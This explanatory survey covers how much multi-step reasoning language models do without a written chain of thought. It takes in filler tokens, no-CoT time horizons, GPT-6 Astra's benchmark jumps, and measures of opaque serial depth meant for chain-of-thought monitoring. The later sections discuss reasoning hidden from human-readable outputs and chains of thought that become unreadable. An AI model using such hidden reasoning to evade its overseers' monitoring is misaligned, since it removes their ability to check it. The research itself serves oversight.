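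Another of Greenblatt's comparisons measures the effect of adding one dependent step. He asked models for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can look up both facts at the same time. On a set of such sums, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. When he asked instead for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, the scores fell to 36% and 7%. Naming an element from its number is easy for these models, so most of the difficulty must come from having to do it after the addition.

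Opus 4.5 did far better when Greenblatt put tables with all the possible links into the prompt. When he also repeated the question and the tables, it correctly answered every two- and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So the model has enough layers to find the end of a longer chain than it can recall from memory. With the links in the prompt, it could use a parallel method such as pointer doubling.

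Hidden reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores, because Google offers no setting that turns the model's reasoning off. To guard against this, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the results.

### What filler tokens add

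Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 reached these scores with the help of filler tokens, meaningless tokens placed between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300:

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

In 2024, Jacob Pfau and two colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use a row of dots in this way to solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they had to answer at once. Those transformers needed training data made for the purpose, whereas Greenblatt's models benefited without any special training.

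In an ordinary transformer, filler tokens can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because the model processes the question and all 300 numbers in one forward pass. If Tesla's age first appears at layer 40, layer 30 can't use it at any position. Unlike a written chain of thought, the fillers carry no results back to the first layer, because they are always the numbers from 1 to 300, whatever the model has worked out.

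Fillers give the model more positions to compute in, each with its own residual stream. In the Tesla question, the word "element" comes before Tesla's name, so nothing computed at "element" can depend on Tesla. A filler position comes after the whole question and can draw on all of it. The model could do the same lookup at several filler positions, so that an error at one matters less, or work on a different candidate at each. Extra parallel work can also replace serial steps, as it does in pointer doubling. A model with fillers might therefore answer questions that have more hops even though its longest chain of serial steps is no longer. Greenblatt's scores don't show which of these happens.

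Repeating the question several times improved accuracy about as much as fillers did. The reason may be similar, since the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second.

### Measuring tasks by human time

Questions about elements and Oscar winners test only a narrow range of reasoning. To compare models across different kinds of task, researchers use the no-CoT time horizon. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model gets right half of the time when it must answer immediately.

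In Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), Greenblatt used a method from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on maths problems and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. These figures rely on Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take the median participant in AIME, a high-school maths contest. Greenblatt says that times from actual people would be better.

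*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, extended the measurement to a suite of more than 30 benchmarks, from arithmetic to chess puzzles. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes how the fit works. The researchers correct each score for guessing and give every benchmark the same weight. They then fit a logistic curve that relates success to human time:

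$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\ln t-\ln h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $p(t)$ is the predicted success rate and $h$ is the horizon, the value of $t$ at which $p(t)$ is 50%. The slope $a$ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more slowly success falls as tasks get longer. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeat the fit 10,000 times on resampled data, allowing for errors in the human times.

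*Think Fast* estimated a horizon of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without …*, estimates that horizons had previously doubled about once a year. The median forecast in *Think Fast*, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The paper also forecast horizons of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

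### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

When Astra came out, Greenblatt wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", as Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported. The follow-up to *Think Fast* supports him. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on nine of the suite's reasoning benchmarks, all without CoT:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
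|---|---|---|
| Following up to ten links given in the prompt | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (keeping track of who believes what) | 59% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

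The gains are large but very uneven. Astra's score rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2 but by only six points on sudoku, which the *Serial Scaling Hypothesis* paper used as its example of a problem that can require many serial steps.

The two models took the tests under slightly different conditions. Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off (Willison, 2026), so the researchers set its reasoning effort to low and told it to give the final answer as its very first token. This instruction was new and helped to get immediate answers, and OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens. The researchers also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5. They doubt that these differences matter much, and a prompt alone seems unlikely to explain gains of 40 or 50 points.

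Fillers helped Astra too. On competition maths, 50 filler tokens added 6.5 points, 500 added 12.4, and 1,000 added 11.6. The gain levelled off, as one might expect if fillers give the model more room for parallel computation and it eventually has enough. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 500 fillers added 3.7 points. Astra's score on the lookup task had no room to improve.

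The argument that fillers can't add serial depth is less secure for Astra. According to Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms …*, OpenAI built part of the model as a looped transformer, which runs the residual stream through the same layers more than once. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* says that in some looped designs, all the passes share one KV cache, the store that attention reads from. A filler position could then use, on its first pass, what an earlier position computed on its last pass, so each filler could extend the chain of serial steps.

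### Why Astra's horizon is uncertain

The researchers estimate from these scores that Astra's no-CoT horizon is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is much weaker evidence than the scores.

Astra gets at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the follow-up. Scores that high don't show how long a task must be before the model fails, and the suite has few long tasks. The 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with a slope of −0.276. At that slope, doubling a task's length lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 45%, so if Astra had scored about five points higher or lower throughout, the estimated horizon would have roughly doubled or halved. When the researchers resampled the data, the interval for the horizon started at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper end.

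To get a usable curve, they added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes and produced the interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. They chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks, and other choices give other answers:

| Change to the short-answer data | Estimated horizon |
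|---|---|
| None | 2.5 hours |
| Saturated benchmarks removed | 9 minutes |
| Ten hypothetical zeros, 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes |
| Three hypothetical zeros, 4 to 16 hours | 43 minutes |
| One hypothetical zero, 32 hours | 1.6 hours |

The last two rows are medians from resampling, which tend to be somewhat higher than direct fits.

A reader of the follow-up objected that the zeros contradict the curve. The curve fitted to the real data does predict that Astra would solve about half of all two-hour tasks and 27% of tasks that take people 96 hours. The researchers reply that the curve isn't informative when so many benchmarks are saturated, and that it would be surprising if Astra could do such long tasks without CoT. They are probably right about 96 hours. It is much less clear that Astra would fail every two-hour task, and the one-hour upper limit depends on assumptions like that one. The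 lower limit has more support, because the estimate stays above 8 minutes even without the saturated benchmarks.

Horizons for single benchmarks avoid the invented data but vary widely. The estimate for competition maths is 24 minutes, with an interval from 17 to 41, which is consistent with a separate estimate of 30 minutes by the UK's AI Security Institute, also for maths alone. The estimates for sudoku and KenKen are 1.5 minutes and 15 seconds. Only 16 benchmarks give a usable value. The follow-up puts their median at 2 to 3 minutes, although the values it lists have a median of about 4. Neither is much more than GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, but the median excludes every benchmark that Astra has mastered, so it understates the progress.

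Astra's 80% horizon, the time a person needs for tasks that Astra completes four times out of five, changes less. It is 1 minute without the hypothetical zeros and 1.5 minutes with them.

### Newly written chains

Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the maths problems in the tests. To check whether Astra could do as well on questions it had never seen, he wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions. He gave each prompt at least 20 times to both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

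Four of the questions form a ladder. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, and the inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's international airport. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade. The others describe it in more and more roundabout ways:

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
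| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The first version takes three hops, from the city to the inventor, from his surname to its length, and from that number to the element. Each further row adds one hop. The difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance, with 50 attempts at each version. The fall from 62% to 20% is too large for that, even though Subramani ran the last version only 20 times. A model that can handle the rest of this question surely knows where Einstein was born, so the extra hop itself must make the question so much harder. A model would behave this way if it were running out of layers, or if it computed the first result too late to use in the later hops.

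Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four to five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, compared with two to three for Sol. He calls the study less systematic than the work on time horizons. Asking the same question 20 times measures accuracy only on that question, and 24 prompts are a small sample. The result makes it hard to attribute Astra's progress on multi-hop questions to leaked test data, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI trained on some of the maths problems.

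He also notes that Astra often fails questions that a person who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes. Neither model ever decoded a short message in a cipher when given one worked example.

### From scores to steps

Astra's perfect score on ten-hop lookup could come from fewer than ten serial steps. Every link is in the prompt, and in the construction by Sanford and colleagues, a transformer needs only five layers for ten hops because it repeatedly doubles how many links each pointer spans. GPT-5.5 may fall short because it has learned a less reliable version of the same parallel method. Longer chains could help show whether Astra uses doubling or follows links one at a time. With doubling, a few more layers would take it from 10 hops to 20 or 40, whereas following links one at a time should require about the same number of layers for each further hop.

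Subramani's questions are better evidence of dependent steps, because Astra has to recall the links and can't prepare them all in advance. But Astra may still skip some steps. Ulm and Belgrade both lie on the Danube and appear together in texts about it, so a model could get from one city to the other without first identifying the river. Subramani accepts that this may happen in some of the questions, but thinks it unlikely for most. Swapping the representation of Belgrade for that of another capital would test this, but that requires access to the model's activations.

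The time a person takes to solve a problem is even less closely related to the number of steps. A person may spend 25 of 30 minutes on a contest problem trying approaches that fail, then solve it in a few lines. A model that recognises the right approach from similar problems needs only those few lines, and one that examines several approaches in parallel needs no more steps than the longest of them. Conversely, a person who knows the facts answers the six-hop question about Einstein's birth city in less than two minutes, but Astra usually fails. So a 30-minute horizon doesn't mean that a model can do 30 minutes of step-by-step thinking in one forward pass, and it can't be converted into a number of hops.

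## Why does training leave depth unused, and can training change that?

On many tasks, trained models seem to take fewer dependent steps than their layers allow. Researchers attribute this partly to the network's design, partly to what training rewards, and partly to where models store facts. But small transformers take about one step per layer when trained on a task that demands it, and large models can carry out longer chains than they discover on their own.

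### Short paths through a residual network

Neural networks learn from the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The training algorithm calculates it backwards, from the output to the first layer. In older deep networks, the gradient often shrank at each layer, so the early layers learned very little. Residual connections, which carry the stream past each layer unchanged, largely removed this obstacle. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) argue in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that the connections did this by giving the gradient short routes around most of the layers.

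Veit and colleagues studied image-recognition networks made of residual blocks. Block $i$ adds its output $f_i$ to its input $y_{i-1}$, so two blocks together compute

$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)$$

The input $y_0$ can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, because every existing path can go through it or around it. A network with $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and $\binom{n}{k}$ of them pass through exactly $k$ blocks. Four blocks give 16 paths, six of which pass through exactly two blocks. The last row of the table shows how the gradient would divide among the 16 paths if it shrank to a quarter (an invented figure) of its size in each block it passed through.

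| Blocks on the path | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Paths left after removing one block | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the gradient | 41% | 41% | 15% | 3% | 0.2% |

The researchers made the same calculation for a real 110-layer network, which has 54 two-layer blocks, and found that more than 95% of its paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. They also measured the gradient along randomly chosen paths and found that it fell roughly exponentially with path length. Almost all of the gradient therefore came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, although these make up only 0.45% of the paths.

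To test whether the network needed its long paths, the researchers retrained it with a random 23 of the 54 blocks active in each batch, so that the path lengths matched those that had carried the gradient. The retrained network's error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% error of the network trained with all blocks active. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced depth with width. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42%, while two 110-layer networks with about as many parameters had errors of 6.61% and 6.37%.

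The number of paths also helps explain why skipping a layer often does little harm. Removing a block always breaks the longest path but leaves most of the short ones intact. When Veit and colleagues removed one block from the 110-layer network, the error usually barely changed, but removing ten raised it to about 20%. In a network without residual connections, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance.

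These results come from image classification, which may need few dependent steps. A path of 34 layers also isn't short for a language model, where it would have room for four hops of eight layers each. Nor are the paths separate computations, because $f_2$ in the equation above receives the sum of $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$, and a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into one part for each term. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) accepts the comparison with an ensemble but argues that the ensemble changes during training, which would make very deep networks easy to train while preserving the advantage of depth.

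Transformers have the same kind of connections, so their layers probably also learn to be useful through short paths first. The residual stream also grows with depth, so later layers contribute relatively less to it. Both effects make long chains of steps harder to learn, but not impossible.

### How extra layers can help without longer chains

On ordinary text, long chains probably reduce the loss less than some other uses of the layers, so training is unlikely to favour them. A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability it gave to that token. A small refinement that raises $p$ from 50% to 50.5% on each of 1,000 tokens lowers the total loss by about 10. If one of those tokens is the answer to a two-hop question, raising its probability from 1% to 90% lowers the total by only 4.5.

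Csordás and colleagues point out that closely matching probabilities has little practical value for most uses of a model, where only the few most likely tokens matter. They find it surprising that models use about half their layers for it. But the training objective rewards this matching on every token, including those that need no reasoning.

Extra layers can provide such refinements by averaging, as Liu and colleagues explain in their study of loss and depth. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers estimates the same correction, and the stream averages their estimates. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ times that of a single estimate. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls in proportion to $1/\ell$, which is close to what they found in real language models.

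Three of the same researchers worked on a follow-up about why layers would come to resemble one another, *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested small attention-only models on prompts containing labelled examples and a new item. The models had to return the average label of the two examples most similar to the item. One version used the standard softmax function, which can concentrate nearly all attention on a few positions. The other used linear attention, which weights examples by their raw similarity and can't fully ignore irrelevant ones.

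Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax, the loss kept falling towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrank roughly in proportion to $1/L$ for every distribution of data they tried. They show that the loss of a model with $L$ layers is exactly

$$\mathcal{R}_L=C_L+\frac{A_L-C_L}{L}$$

Here $A_L$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C_L$ is the part of the error that the layers share. If $A_L$ is 5 and $C_L$ is 1, averaging four layers gives a loss of 2 and averaging eight gives 1.5. Averaging more layers reduces the errors that differ between them but not the shared error.

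In an easier version of the task, the model had to output the label of a single matching example. One softmax attention layer solved this completely, so adding layers didn't help. Linear attention needed progressively more layers to learn the weaker patterns in the data. Softmax may therefore reduce the use of depth by making individual layers powerful enough to solve the whole task.

The main experiment, however, has averaging built in. All layers read the same fixed examples, and the researchers note that the model is equivalent to a set of parallel predictors. No layer could have built on another's result even if that had helped. Peng and colleagues report similar signs after relaxing some of these restrictions. Their work gives a plausible reason for layers to act as an ensemble, but it doesn't show that language models lack longer chains.

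Averaging is also compatible with several dependent steps. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted the tokens of the landmark's name, then restored one hidden state at a time and measured how much this recovered the right answer. Two groups of layers mattered, and they interpret the earlier group as retrieving memories of the Space Needle and the later one as extracting "Seattle" from those memories in response to "downtown". Within each group, the layers may average out one another's errors, as in the invented 80-layer model. If a deeper model only adds layers to existing groups, the loss falls while the number of dependent steps stays the same.

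### The cost of a second copy

To chain remembered facts, a model may also need a second copy of a fact in a later layer, as Biran and colleagues pointed out. Training is unlikely to produce that copy unless the text often requires the fact as a second hop, and the copy takes up weights that could store something else. This would help explain why Yao and colleagues' small models needed exponentially more training data as the number of hops grew.

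Running the same layers more than once would avoid the duplication. In *Encode, Think, Decode*, Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025) trained OLMo-2 1B to run four of its middle layers five times, which raised its GSM8K score from 44% to 57%.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

Ordinary training can produce a chain of steps when the task requires one and the layers aren't needed for anything else. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 numbered nodes (*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, 2024). The prompt lists the tree's links in random order, then a goal at the end of one branch, then the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. At a fork, it has to work out which way leads to the goal before it writes the next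 node. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

The researchers then worked out how it does this. Suppose the tree contains the links 3→8, 8→5 and 5→12, and the goal is 12:

1. In layer 1, attention copies the start of each link to the position of its end. The position of "12" in the link 5→12 now also holds "5". The goal, 12, moves to the last position in the prompt.
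2. In layer 2, attention at the last position looks for the link that ends in 12 and brings back its start, 5.
3. In layer 3, it looks for the link that ends in 5 and brings back 8. In layer 4, it brings back 3.

Each layer after the first climbs one level, so a six-layer model can climb five. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do this "deduction heads". They resemble induction heads but follow a link backwards, from its end to its start.

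To test the explanation, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at that level. If the head in layer 3 passes on only the node two levels above the goal, the replacement should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five links, the model kept nearly all of its performance. This comes close to the demonstration of $n$ dependent steps described earlier, because the researchers know what each layer computes and how the next layer uses it.

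On paths of more than five links, the model also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, using other positions in the prompt as working memory, and joins the pieces at the last position. Like pointer doubling, this covers more links than there are layers. If that isn't enough, the model checks whether the nodes just below its current node are end points and uses the result to make a guess.

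The training task may have made this algorithm easier to find. The model writes the whole path, so each example includes decisions near the goal, which take one or two lookups, and decisions near the root, which take more. A model that has learned to climb one level gets some of these decisions right, and can improve by repeating the same operation in the next layer.

### Arithmetic learned from scratch

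Csordás and colleagues asked whether the fixed use of depth they had seen in Llama and Qwen came from the architecture or from the training objective, next-token prediction. If the architecture is the cause, changing it could help models reason in their activations, but if the objective is the cause, a new architecture trained the same way may not help.

They trained standard transformers and MoEUT models, which reuse the same weights at successive depths, on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset. Each model had 244 million parameters. One version of each design learned to predict both questions and answers, and the other learned to predict only answers. The numbers in a question are largely unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them uses part of its capacity to spread probability over many possible digits.

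The researchers applied residual erasure, their test of how late in the network an answer still depends on each token, to four problems. In all of the models, tokens for later steps of a calculation stayed important until later layers. This effect was stronger in MoEUT, and models that weren't trained to predict the questions used more of their layers for the answer. Both the architecture and the training objective therefore seem to affect how much depth a model uses.

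Accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training shows a similar but less consistent pattern:

| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

MoEUT did best when it trained only on answers. When both designs also had to predict questions, it did worse than the standard transformer despite using more of its depth, so using more layers doesn't guarantee a better method.

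The fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B showed no comparable shift for most problems, and computing the loss only on the answers made no difference. Csordás and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be too weak to change behavior learned in pretraining. Curth and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models did use more layers for longer family stories, but they became worse at predicting ordinary text. The from-scratch result needs checking on more examples, since it relies on the researchers' reading of only four, and they say an automatic measure would be better.

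### Planning on a star graph

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested whether models can discover a chain of hidden steps when training rewards only the final answer. The task uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length run from a central source. The prompt lists all the links in random order, then gives the source and a target at the end of one branch. The model must immediately name the first node on the way to the target.

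For example, suppose the source is 4, the branches are 4–7–2–9 and 4–1–8–5, and the target is 9. The answer is 7. Both neighbours of the source look alike, so the model has to trace the branch, most simply by going back from 9 to 2 and then from 2 to 7. Xu and colleagues count three planning steps here because the branch has three nodes beyond the source, but the model needs only two lookups because it can stop at the node next to the source. Their five steps therefore correspond to four lookups, and their seven steps to six.

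Guessing works better with fewer branches, so they convert accuracy into a skill score. With $k$ branches,

$$\mathrm{Skill}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing among the source's neighbours scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The graphs had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches, and a model counted as able to plan at a given length if it clearly beat chance with at least one of these branch counts.

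In each training run, all graphs had the same number of branches and the same branch length. The researchers started with branches of three steps and increased the length until the model no longer learned. For each language model, they then took the version that had learned the hardest graphs and tested it on longer branches without further training.

| Model | Training examples per run | Longest branch learned | Longest branch solved at test time |
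|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 10,000 | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 | at least 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2,000 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 8 or 9 |

(The paper's summary gives eight steps as the maximum, but its detailed results put GPT-4o at nine.)

Scaling from a transformer with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps to what models could learn. Size helped much more with handling additional branches. The small transformer failed on three-step graphs with ten branches, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved them perfectly.

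Outside researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so Xu and colleagues prompted it instead, with its reasoning turned off. It managed five steps from instructions alone and seven after seeing three solved examples, but failed at eight. The other models never managed more steps with solved examples than with fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues therefore treat seven as a rough guide to what GPT-5.4 could learn, though it might manage more with fine-tuning.

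### Finding a method and carrying it out

A shortage of layers doesn't explain the small transformer's limit, because versions with 16 and 32 layers also failed to learn four-step graphs, as did versions with more attention heads or a wider residual stream. The models first learned to name some neighbour of the source, which gives the same accuracy as guessing. Then they either jumped to nearly perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs and got no better on new ones.

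An all-or-nothing reward would produce this pattern. A model that learns to go back two links on a long branch reaches a node in the middle, but that node doesn't identify the right neighbour of the source. The model still has to guess, so training doesn't reinforce the partial method. On Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, by contrast, two correct lookups are enough for some decisions.

The tests on longer branches provide the clearest evidence that discovering a multi-step strategy is harder than executing it. Models trained on graphs with six or more steps stayed at chance, but models trained on five steps solved some of those graphs, so their layers could evidently carry out the longer computation. Accuracy fell as branches grew, and the models often erred by choosing a node on the correct branch that was too close to the target. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors, as one would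 expect if the model traced the branch backwards and stopped too soon.

The small transformer's attention maps also suggest backtracking. When the model solved graphs with four or five branches, its attention fell on the target in early layers and moved along the branch towards the source in later ones. The researchers didn't intervene on these steps, so the evidence is weaker than for the tree-climbing model.

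The number of steps a model can discover may depend partly on luck. Qwen 3 32B learned five-step graphs with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o learned them with every number of branches except four. Tracing a branch of a given length takes the same number of lookups however many branches there are, so a shortage of layers wouldn't produce such scattered failures. More training runs or more data might raise some of the limits, especially for GPT-4o, which had only 100 examples. Xu and colleagues can't rule out an effect of more data, but think it unlikely because the failures are so abrupt.

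The steps may not all be serial either. Xu and colleagues consider methods that trace a path forwards or backwards one link at a time, but every link is in the prompt, so a model could also use a parallel method such as pointer doubling. A model that solves an eight-step graph may therefore have taken fewer than seven dependent lookups.

Teaching the steps explicitly removed most of the difficulty. When Xu and colleagues trained language models to write the nodes from the target back to the source's neighbour, all of them learned within about 20 updates, even on branches of 20 nodes. The researchers then tried to train the small transformer to do these steps without writing them. They first trained it to write the whole sequence, then removed nodes from the start of the required text one at a time until only the answer remained. With two branches, the eight-layer model learned to solve six-step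 graphs without writing any intermediate nodes, twice the length it had learned from answers alone. With more branches, this training didn't increase the length it could solve. Two branches are a special case because a model can follow one of them forwards and choose the other if it doesn't reach the target.

Mixing easy and hard problems works even better. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which small transformers trained on both shallow and deep search problems reached nearly perfect accuracy at 15 or more steps in one forward pass. With this mix, the model only has to repeat something it can already do one more time for each additional step.

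Pretraining text is closer to that mixture than to graphs of a single length, because it contains many short chains and some longer ones. The limits in *The Depth Ceiling* may therefore underestimate what large-scale training can teach. GPT-5.4 failed on eight-step graphs, and half a year later GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on lookups of up to ten links. These results are consistent with that possibility, but the tasks differ and Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once.

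## How is the depth available for unwritten reasoning calculated?

A transformer that runs 40 layers twice has as much room for dependent steps as one that runs 80 different layers once, so the number of layers doesn't always show how much depth a model has available. The number of operations a layer performs in sequence also varies between models. If a model can pass hidden states from its last layer back to its first, a chain of steps can continue far beyond one forward pass. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Redwood Research have therefore defined measures that count elementary operations and restart the count only where the model produces something people can read.

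### Opaque serial depth

The measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind introduced is called opaque serial depth. They treat a model's whole computation as a circuit that works with real numbers. Each gate in the circuit can do one of two things:

- combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one
- apply a function made of smooth pieces to a single number, such as a square root or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero

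Because a gate takes at most two numbers, adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up.

The researchers then mark some points in the circuit as interpretable, meaning people can understand what they contain. The prompt and the tokens a model writes normally count as interpretable, but the residual stream doesn't. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable point to another with no interpretable point in between. When a model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning, the count restarts at each token, so the depth is that of a single forward pass.

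Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition refers to the shallowest one of reasonable size:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\ \max_{P\ \text{in}\ C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes the function $f$ with a number of gates polynomial in the number of parameters, and $P$ is any path through $C$. Finding the shallowest such circuit for a real network is probably infeasible, so researchers measure the longest path through one circuit that computes $f$, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

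Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

| Part | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight, apply ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights, add them in two rounds, apply ReLU | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights, add them in two rounds | 1 + 2 = 3 |

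The bound is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the true minimum depth is 1, because the network computes a piecewise-linear function of one number and the definition allows any such function as a single gate. Large networks have far too many inputs to count as a single gate, but their bounds may also be well above the minimum.

### Upper bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same accounting to Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back over at most 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and each takes 181 steps at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. Looking up the embedding, the final normalisation and the output matrix add 48 steps:

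$$22\times169+4\times181+48=4{,}490$$

| Model | Layers | Width | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because depth grows with the logarithm of the width. All four models use between 173 and 188 steps per layer, so within this family the number of layers is nearly as informative as the full calculation.

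The researchers also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, whereas checking one by hand can take hours. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand. For example, it may count adding a constant to a sum as an extra step, although the constant could be one more term in the sum.

The researchers used the program to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sublayers. Both use about the same number of parameters per token. The program gave 4,096 for the mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma, and they concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts, because the mixture-of-experts model also had 28 layers instead of 48, a narrower stream and a text length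 of only 512 tokens.

The same program gave the opposite ranking for the newer Gemma 4 models. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, report a bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for an ordinary version with 31 billion. They explain that the code sorts tokens by expert to run faster, then restores the original order. The program counts this sorting as depth, although the model could compute the same answer without it.

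### Deciding what people can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points are interpretable. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using a point's content, or considering whether training pushed that content to resemble human writing.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research replace this judgement with a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth". A model's outputs count as readable only if they meet three conditions:

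- The model learned to produce them in pretraining on material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model still chooses from the same set of outputs, without added vectors or invented symbols.
- Its developers haven't changed it to treat the outputs as a different type of data, such as encoded activations.

These conditions also rule out training that sends gradients back through the outputs, since this could turn them into a private code.

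NLS depth doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the text, so it stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish. A low value therefore doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues defined NLS depth this way so that developers can determine it from a model's design and training plan before they train the model.

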